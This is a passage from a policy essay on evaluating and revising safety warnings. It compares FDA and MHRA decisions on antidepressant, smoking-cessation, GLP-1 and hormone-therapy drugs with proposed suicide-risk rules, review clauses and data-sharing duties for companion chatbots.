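The proxy in the last row is as poor as Barber and Miller judged the antidepressant one to be. It catches 40 per cent of the true cases, and a third of the cases it counts are something else. With this proxy, the same rule produces a measured fall of 6.7 per cent instead of 10, and evaluators need almost four times as much data to detect it equally well. If the unrelated cases rose by 20 per cent, the measured fall would disappear.

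A 10 per cent fall in all youth suicides is also very optimistic. If a fifth of young people confide in companion chatbots, and the rule prevents 10 per cent of suicides among them, the state's total falls by 2 per cent, or 7 deaths a year. Detecting that would take over a hundred years of data on each side of the start date. Detecting a 2 per cent fall in hospital-treated self-harm would take two or three years on each side, or somewhat more in practice, because real counts vary by more than chance alone. The state should still record suicides, but it should announce in advance that it won't treat an unchanged number as evidence that the rule failed.

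### Publishing the analysis plan first

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published their analysis plan before collecting any follow-up data. They surveyed 436 adolescents before the age limit began and 408 of them again about three months later. Their main analysis compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. This *regression discontinuity* design assumes that nothing else important changes abruptly at the cut-off.

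For daily social media use, the estimated difference at age 16 was about 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −92 to +83, which is compatible with a large decrease, a large increase or no effect. Only 87 participants were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included, and the team had planned its sample to detect a difference as large as 90 versus 45 per cent, so the study had little chance of detecting a modest effect.

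The same survey can produce a more striking result. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. A simple difference-in-differences would put the law's effect at a reduction of about 17 percentage points (calculated from unrounded figures), and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

A supporter of the age limit could publish only the second analysis, and a critic only the first. Because Barnes and colleagues had committed to the first in advance, readers know they did not choose it for its result. The 17-point result is worth testing again at the follow-up planned for December 2026, but there are reasons to doubt it. Daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, whom the law also covers, and children under 16 now have a reason to understate their use.

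The plan should also set the dates of the follow-up surveys. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that compliance among Australian 14- and 15-year-olds fell from about 25 per cent four months after the age limit began to about 5 per cent two months later. Teenagers said they would comply only if two out of three of their peers did. A rule introduced by birth month may therefore fail if it covers only half of a group of friends, even where a rule covering all of them would succeed. This is probably a smaller problem for companion chatbots, which people mostly use alone.

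Because the Australian law took effect nationwide, eSafety has no comparison group of children who weren't subject to it. It plans to compare children who comply with children who don't, but those who comply may have stricter parents or fewer problems. eSafety acknowledges that this comparison can't rule out other explanations for any differences it finds.

### Getting data from the companies

An evaluation won't work well without the companies' records, and existing laws require companies to share very little of them. Reports under California's SB 243 may include only the number of crisis referrals and descriptions of the company's protocols. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law has neither requirement, so the reports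 won't show whether, say, 10,000 referrals reached most of the users in danger or only a few.

The California law does not pay for an evaluation either. The bill set aside no money, according to the summary in the state legislature's *CA SB243*. Oregon also requires annual filings from companies, according to Orrick. In Australia, the regulator funds the evaluation, and the law requires a separate independent review within two years.

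The European Union goes further for other products. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying certain serious risks. This requirement does not cover a companion chatbot that is neither a platform nor a search engine.

Without such a duty, evaluators depend on volunteers. eSafety invited 3,036 families to let an app record which other apps their child used. Of these, 940 agreed, 318 installed it and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. Only 283 completed the forms for linking the child's survey answers to health records. At the rate of hospital-treated self-harm assumed above, there would be about one case a year among 283 children.

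The low numbers also show how seriously families take privacy, and conversations with a companion chatbot are far more intimate than a list of apps. But a comparison between states doesn't need names or transcripts. A company can report how many users it had, how long they talked and how many it flagged, by state, age group and month, and the health department can supply hospital counts in the same form. These totals can't show whether the teenagers who spoke to a counsellor were the ones who improved. To learn that, the state would need consent and an independent body to link the records, as eSafety has arranged. Protecting privacy also reduces accuracy. eSafety chose not to record web addresses, so its app misses any social media use in a browser.

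Companies will object that detailed figures reveal trade secrets or teach people how to evade the safety software. The risk of evasion is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to refuse researchers who work under confidentiality rules. eSafety's agreements with its academic partners suggest a workable arrangement, in which the agency may check a manuscript for errors and confidential information but can't stop publication. A chatbot company could have the same rights.

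Most of these laws already leave enough time for a survey before they take effect. This matters because a legislature that has just heard from bereaved parents may object to waiting for one. Oregon's law takes effect nine months after the governor signed it in March 2026, and Nebraska's takes effect more than fourteen months after enactment. BMJ Group's *Adolescent social media restrictions may reduce some harms while shifting others* describes an analysis that also concludes that broader evaluation need not delay action.

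A stronger objection to the staggered start is that half the teenagers would wait six months for a feature that might save some of them. The state could justify the wait if it had too few counsellors to serve everyone at once, or if there were a real chance that the feature would do harm. Otherwise it should start the rule for everyone at once and use other states for comparison. In an emergency, it could start the rule the next day and still have a partial baseline, provided the law required companies to keep the previous year's usage records until evaluators had extracted the totals.

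## Revising or withdrawing a warning

After a rule is evaluated, the regulator has to decide whether to keep it. The FDA removed a warning about psychiatric harm from two stop-smoking drugs in 2016 and asked companies to remove another from weight-loss drugs in 2026, but it has kept the antidepressant boxed warning for more than two decades.

### The stop-smoking drugs

Varenicline (Chantix) and bupropion (Zyban) help people quit smoking. Bupropion is also sold as the antidepressant Wellbutrin. In 2009 the FDA gave Chantix and Zyban boxed warnings about psychiatric side effects. It acted on Chantix after reports of suicidal tendencies, hostility and depression in some patients (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*). Quitting nicotine can itself make people irritable and depressed, so the reports could not show whether the drugs were to blame.

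The FDA also required the manufacturers, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, to run a large randomised trial, called EAGLES. In *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*, Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016) describe assigning 8,144 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or placebo. Everyone took two kinds of pill and wore a patch, with at most one of the three active, so neither the smokers nor the staff knew who was getting which treatment. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up. About half the smokers had a psychiatric disorder, most often depression or bipolar disorder.

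At every visit, trained interviewers asked 25 questions about psychiatric symptoms. Most of the antidepressant trials had a weakness here, because they relied on patients to bring up such symptoms themselves. The main outcome included 16 kinds of event, from agitation to suicide. Events had to be at least moderately severe to count, and four of the more common kinds, such as anxiety, counted only if they were severe. The researchers counted an event whether or not the local doctor thought the drug had caused it.

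| Treatment | Events in smokers without a psychiatric disorder | Events in smokers with one |
|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 13 of 990 (1.3%) | 67 of 1,026 (6.5%) |
| Bupropion | 22 of 989 (2.2%) | 68 of 1,017 (6.7%) |
| Nicotine patch | 25 of 1,006 (2.5%) | 53 of 1,016 (5.2%) |
| Placebo | 24 of 999 (2.4%) | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) |

The results are reassuring for smokers without a psychiatric disorder but less clear for those with one. In the latter group, the risk was 1.6 percentage points higher with varenicline than with placebo (95 per cent interval −0.4 to 3.6) and 1.8 points higher with bupropion (−0.2 to 3.8). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out an increase of more than three events per hundred people.

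Those estimates are close to the two extra cases per hundred that led to the antidepressant boxed warning. But the antidepressant figure was statistically significant and covered only suicidality, while the EAGLES outcome also included agitation and panic. In a separate interview about suicide, 27 of 1,017 smokers with a disorder reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour on varenicline, compared with 25 of 1,006 on placebo and 15 of 1,012 on bupropion. Severe events were about equally common in all four groups, and the only suicide during treatment was on placebo. Varenicline more than tripled the odds of quitting compared with placebo, so smokers who avoided it out of fear could miss a much better chance of quitting.

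The FDA removed the boxed warning from the quit-smoking drug Chantix on 16 December 2016. It said the risk of mental health side effects from Chantix and Zyban was "lower than previously suspected" but still present, especially in people with a mental illness (FDA, 2016). Most people who had these side effects were not hospitalized or otherwise seriously harmed, according to UW-CTRI's *FDA Removes Boxed Warnings from 2 Quit-Smoking Medications* (2017). The FDA removed only the wording about quitting smoking from Zyban's boxed warning. It kept the antidepressant warning because Zyban's active ingredient, bupropion, is an antidepressant, as Psychiatric News' *FDA to Remove, Update Boxed Warnings on Mental Health Side Effects* (2016) explains.

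The trial excluded smokers whose psychiatric illness was unstable or who seemed at high risk of suicide, and National Elf Service's *Have the EAGLES landed?* cautions that the findings may not apply to people with untreated or unstable illness. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline paid for the trial, and five of the ten authors worked for them. But the companies designed it in consultation with the FDA, and an independent committee monitored the safety data, so they had less room to bias the result than if they had run the trial alone.

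Removing the boxed warning also took a long time. The first smokers joined the trial more than two years after the warning, and the FDA removed the box almost two years after the trial ended. Meanwhile, the warning was probably distorting other evidence. Anthenelli and colleagues note that doctors may have steered sicker patients away from the two drugs, which would make the drugs look safer in health records than they were.

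### Weight-loss drugs and hormone therapy

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. When the FDA approved Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound for obesity, it required a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Other weight-loss drugs already carried this warning because of reports from patients, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Asks Companies to Remove Suicide Risk Warning From GLP-1 RA Labels*. The diabetes versions never had it, although Ozempic, which is for diabetes, is the same compound as Wegovy. The warning that the FDA asked companies to remove was in the label's "Warnings and Precautions" section and was not a boxed warning, according to Serebrov (2026), *GLP-1 obesity drugs cleared of suicide warning*.

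The FDA began a review after receiving reports about GLP-1 drugs in 2023, and in January 2026 it asked the companies to remove the suicide warning from the labels. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the agency had compared 60,338 people on the drugs with 47,572 on placebo in 91 trials and found no increased risk. *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the agency also relied on a large study of insurance claims.

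Trials of this size can rule out quite a small increase in risk. If 2 in every 1,000 people on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, the trials would very probably detect a rise to 3 in every 1,000 among people on the drug. But the main Wegovy trials excluded people with recent major depression or a past suicide attempt, so the evidence is weakest for the patients a doctor would worry about most.

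Hormone therapy for the menopause is a more disputed case, because the warning came from a large randomised trial. In the Women's Health Initiative, researchers gave oestrogen plus progestin or placebo to 16,608 women with an average age of 63. They stopped the trial ahead of schedule in 2002. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were about eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes and seven more coronary events than in the placebo group. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2003.

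On 10 November 2025 the agency announced that it would remove the statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box. It kept the statement about cancer of the womb lining on products that contain only oestrogen. It argued that women who start treatment before 60, or within ten years of the menopause, have a better balance of benefits and risks than the older women in the trial, though it did not argue that the trial had been wrong. It also argued that the box had frightened many of these younger women away from treatment.

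This argument is reasonable for heart disease but weaker for breast cancer. In 2019 an international group pooled observational studies and estimated that taking oestrogen plus daily progestin for five years from age 50 would cause one extra breast cancer in every 50 users over 20 years. Many doctors had wanted the FDA to remove the box from low-dose vaginal oestrogen, little of which reaches the bloodstream, but the agency's decision went much further. Critics also objected to the process. The FDA had heard from a panel of invited experts, most of whom favoured hormone therapy, instead of a formal advisory committee. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, had already argued publicly that the dangers were exaggerated.

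### Why the antidepressant box is still there

Khan and colleagues cite hormone therapy and epilepsy drugs as precedents for removing the antidepressant box. Epilepsy drugs are a poor precedent because the FDA never gave them a box for suicidality. Stop-smoking drugs are a better one because the FDA moved their suicidality information from the box to "Warnings and Precautions", as Khan and colleagues want it to do for antidepressants. But the FDA did so after a trial had failed to confirm what the reports suggested, whereas the antidepressant warning already rests on randomised trials that no later trial has overturned.

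The case for removal therefore depends mainly on how much harm the warning does. If it still keeps depressed teenagers from treatment, removing it could help them even though the risk is real. But prescribing has recovered, so removal would probably change less now than it would have in 2006.

Stone and colleagues argue that removing the warning could do harm. They start from an analysis of 232 trials in which about 85 per cent of patients on antidepressants improved no more than they would have on placebo. They expect any extra prescriptions to go largely to people with milder illness, who have less to gain but still risk becoming suicidal. This is plausible, but the same figure means that about 15 in 100 patients did benefit from the drug, many more than the one or two in 100 children whom the drugs make suicidal. However, the two outcomes are not equally serious, and the drugs work less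 well in children.

The FDA's own view is unclear. Khan and colleagues present a defence of the boxed warning as the agency's. It concerns doctors who mistake a drug reaction for a worsening illness. Stone and colleagues say they wrote this defence in comments on a draft, and that none of them works for the FDA any longer.

A new trial is unlikely to settle whether to withdraw the warning. Suppose the FDA would remove it if a trial ruled out more than 5 extra cases of suicidality per 1,000 young patients, and that 20 per 1,000 become suicidal on placebo. Even if the drug caused no extra cases, the trial would need about 12,300 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of meeting that standard. The total of 24,600 is more than five times the number of patients in all the trials behind the original warning.

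The FDA could more easily study the warning. It could work with hospitals and clinics so that prescribing software shows the current boxed warning to some doctors, chosen at random, and a version with the actual numbers to others. If the second group treated more teenagers with severe depression and followed them up at least as often, the agency would have a good reason to change the wording.

### Britain strengthens its warning

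Britain has moved in the opposite direction. On 15 October 2026 its medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning for the patient leaflets inside antidepressant packets. It also expects companies to supply a patient card, and a separate safety leaflet for doctors to hand out is due in 2027.

Patients and families had complained that the old leaflets did not explain the risk properly. An expert group met between May 2024 and July 2025, according to the MHRA's safety bulletin *Antidepressants* (2026). In a ministerial answer to Parliament, *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors*, Ahmed (2025) explained that the agency still had to settle its position with 105 companies that hold licences for the 28 drugs. The announcement came 29 months after the group first met.

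The American boxed warning mainly advises prescribers. The British one advises patients to tell someone they trust that they are taking the medicine, and to have that person read the leaflet. It lists what to watch for, such as new agitation or suicidal thoughts, and where to get help. This is more useful to a family than a general statement of risk.

The new leaflet could mislead by saying that the risk is highest in adults under 25 but "applies to people of all ages treated with these medicines". In the FDA's adult trials, suicidality was less common on the drugs than on placebo after the age of 25. The statement could still be true of some people, if the drugs harm a few older patients while helping more. But a 70-year-old would not learn from it that the average effect at that age seems to be protective.

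The MHRA knew that the warning might discourage people from taking the medicine. Its chief safety officer said the aim was "not to discourage use", and the card begins with a statement that the medicine is effective. The agency's guidance page, *Antidepressants*, describes a focus group of patients who helped to make the message clear. It does not mention a test of whether people who read the warning would refuse treatment, though people can overreact to a warning they understand.

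Unlike the FDA in 2004, the MHRA announced an evaluation together with the warning. Manufacturers will monitor its effects under their risk management plans, and the agency will run a study in the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of family doctors' records. The records cover the years before the change, so researchers have a baseline. The guidance gives no date for the study's results and does not specify which findings would lead the agency to change the warning. The expert group's detailed reasoning is in a separate assessment report.

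Regulators sometimes review their past decisions. MHRA's *Safety Public Assessment Reports* lists a 2026 review of the impact of the agency's own recommendations about isotretinoin, an acne drug. Australia's regulator, the TGA, re-examined antidepressants and youth suicide in 2020 and 2021. It found too little evidence to conclude that prescribing was raising the suicide rate, and the health department commissioned a new analysis of prescribing.

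### Review clauses in AI laws

A review clause requires a rule to be re-examined at a set date or when set evidence arrives. Some AI laws already have one. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and to report on the whole law by August 2029. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology is to advise every year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions need updating. Australia's social media age limit also has a two-year review.

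Utah went further and set its 2024 AI law to expire in May 2025. As that date approached, the legislature extended the law to July 2027. An expiry date forces lawmakers to vote, but it doesn't ensure that they will have better evidence by then.

All of these clauses set dates, but none sets a level of evidence that would lead to a change. Without one, supporters and opponents can each read the same results as confirming what they already believed, as they have with the antidepressant box.

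### A review clause for a chatbot warning

Suppose a state has reports of harm but no proof, and requires companion chatbots to warn users that heavy use may worsen suicidal thoughts. The law could set the first review for two years after the warning starts, and require an earlier one if results from a large trial come out before then.

A rule that withdraws the warning if studies find "no significant increase" would let a company clear its product by paying for a trial too small to detect the harm. If a chatbot doubled the share of users with suicidal thoughts or behaviour from 2 to 4 per cent, a trial with 200 people in each group would miss the difference about four times in five.

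Using the whole confidence interval would be better. The state could agree to withdraw the warning if the interval for extra cases lies entirely below 5 per 1,000 users, strengthen it if the interval lies entirely above 5, and otherwise keep it while the study continues. Under the same assumptions as for antidepressants, a trial would need about 24,600 people to have a good chance of clearing a harmless chatbot. Recruiting that many people is hard for a drug company but feasible for a chatbot company with millions of users.

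The EAGLES trial tested the drugs but not the warning about them. The chatbot clause should require a test of both the chatbot and its warning, in which a random group of consenting adults doesn't see the warning. If people who see it end up more distressed than those who don't, or stop confiding in anyone, the state should rewrite or withdraw it, even if the chatbot turns out to be dangerous. The state would then need another way to protect users, such as a limit on the chatbot's behaviour.

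One named official, such as the head of the state's health department, should have to publish a decision, with reasons, within 90 days of the review. The law must also say what happens if the official does nothing. Companies gain from every delay if the warning lapses by default, but officials have little reason to review it again if it continues. The default could depend on how much the rule restricts people. A short notice could continue until someone withdraws it, while an age limit that cuts off millions of teenagers could lapse unless the legislature renews it.

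### When the company replaces the model

Data collection for EAGLES took just over three years. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months, even though many users fought to keep it. Regulators writing a review clause for chatbots have to assume that the company will replace the model before a study of it ends.

Replacing the model should not remove the warning, or a company could escape unwelcome findings by releasing an update. But it would be unfair to carry over only the bad findings, because a suspected product could then never be cleared of suspicion.

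Makers of generic drugs face a similar problem, and they show that their tablets deliver the same amount of the drug to the blood instead of repeating the original trials. Chatbots have no measure this simple, but blinded raters could compare how the old and new models reply to several thousand difficult messages, including some from very long conversations. If the new model's replies are about as risky, the earlier findings should still apply, whether good or bad. If they are clearly safer or riskier, the study should restart with the new model, and the warning should stay in the meantime.

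This comparison could miss a danger that builds up over months. The law could therefore also require the company to keep the old model running for people in the study, unless that model proves dangerous. If the company also had to move other users to the new model in random order, it would learn within weeks whether distress was rising or falling among those who had switched.

### Who might capture the review

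Companies have the most obvious interest in whether a warning is withdrawn. Bloomberg Law wrote in *FDA Wants Suicide Warning Removed From Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026) that the decision "lifts a cloud" over products with surging demand. That interest doesn't make the decision wrong, and EAGLES shows that companies can pay for a credible trial if the regulator helps design it. Chatbot companies also control the data, so it would be safer for them to pay into a fund and let the regulator choose the researchers.

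Politicians can distort a review too. Dawson and Pies report that the US health secretary told Congress that the antidepressant box warns of "suicidal, homicidal behavior". The box does not mention homicide. An official who believes it does may greatly overestimate the evidence against the drugs, and the secretary's department includes the FDA, which decides whether to revise the warning.

Thresholds agreed in advance help against both kinds of pressure, because anyone who wants to ignore the result has to say so openly. But lobbyists can also influence the thresholds. If the state agreed to withdraw the warning unless a chatbot caused 50 extra cases per 1,000 users, almost every product would lose its warning. Independent statisticians should calculate how many people a product could harm without reaching each proposed threshold, and the state should publish those figures before the legislature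 votes.

The official also needs some freedom to depart from the thresholds, since a study may reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure. When the official does depart from them, the published decision should include what the thresholds would have required.

Bereaved families will usually speak at a review, as they did in Britain, and the regulator should hear them. People who missed out on something useful because of a warning are much less likely to come forward, because most of them don't know they missed it. The regulator will have to look for them by asking people who stopped using the chatbot after seeing the warning what they did instead.
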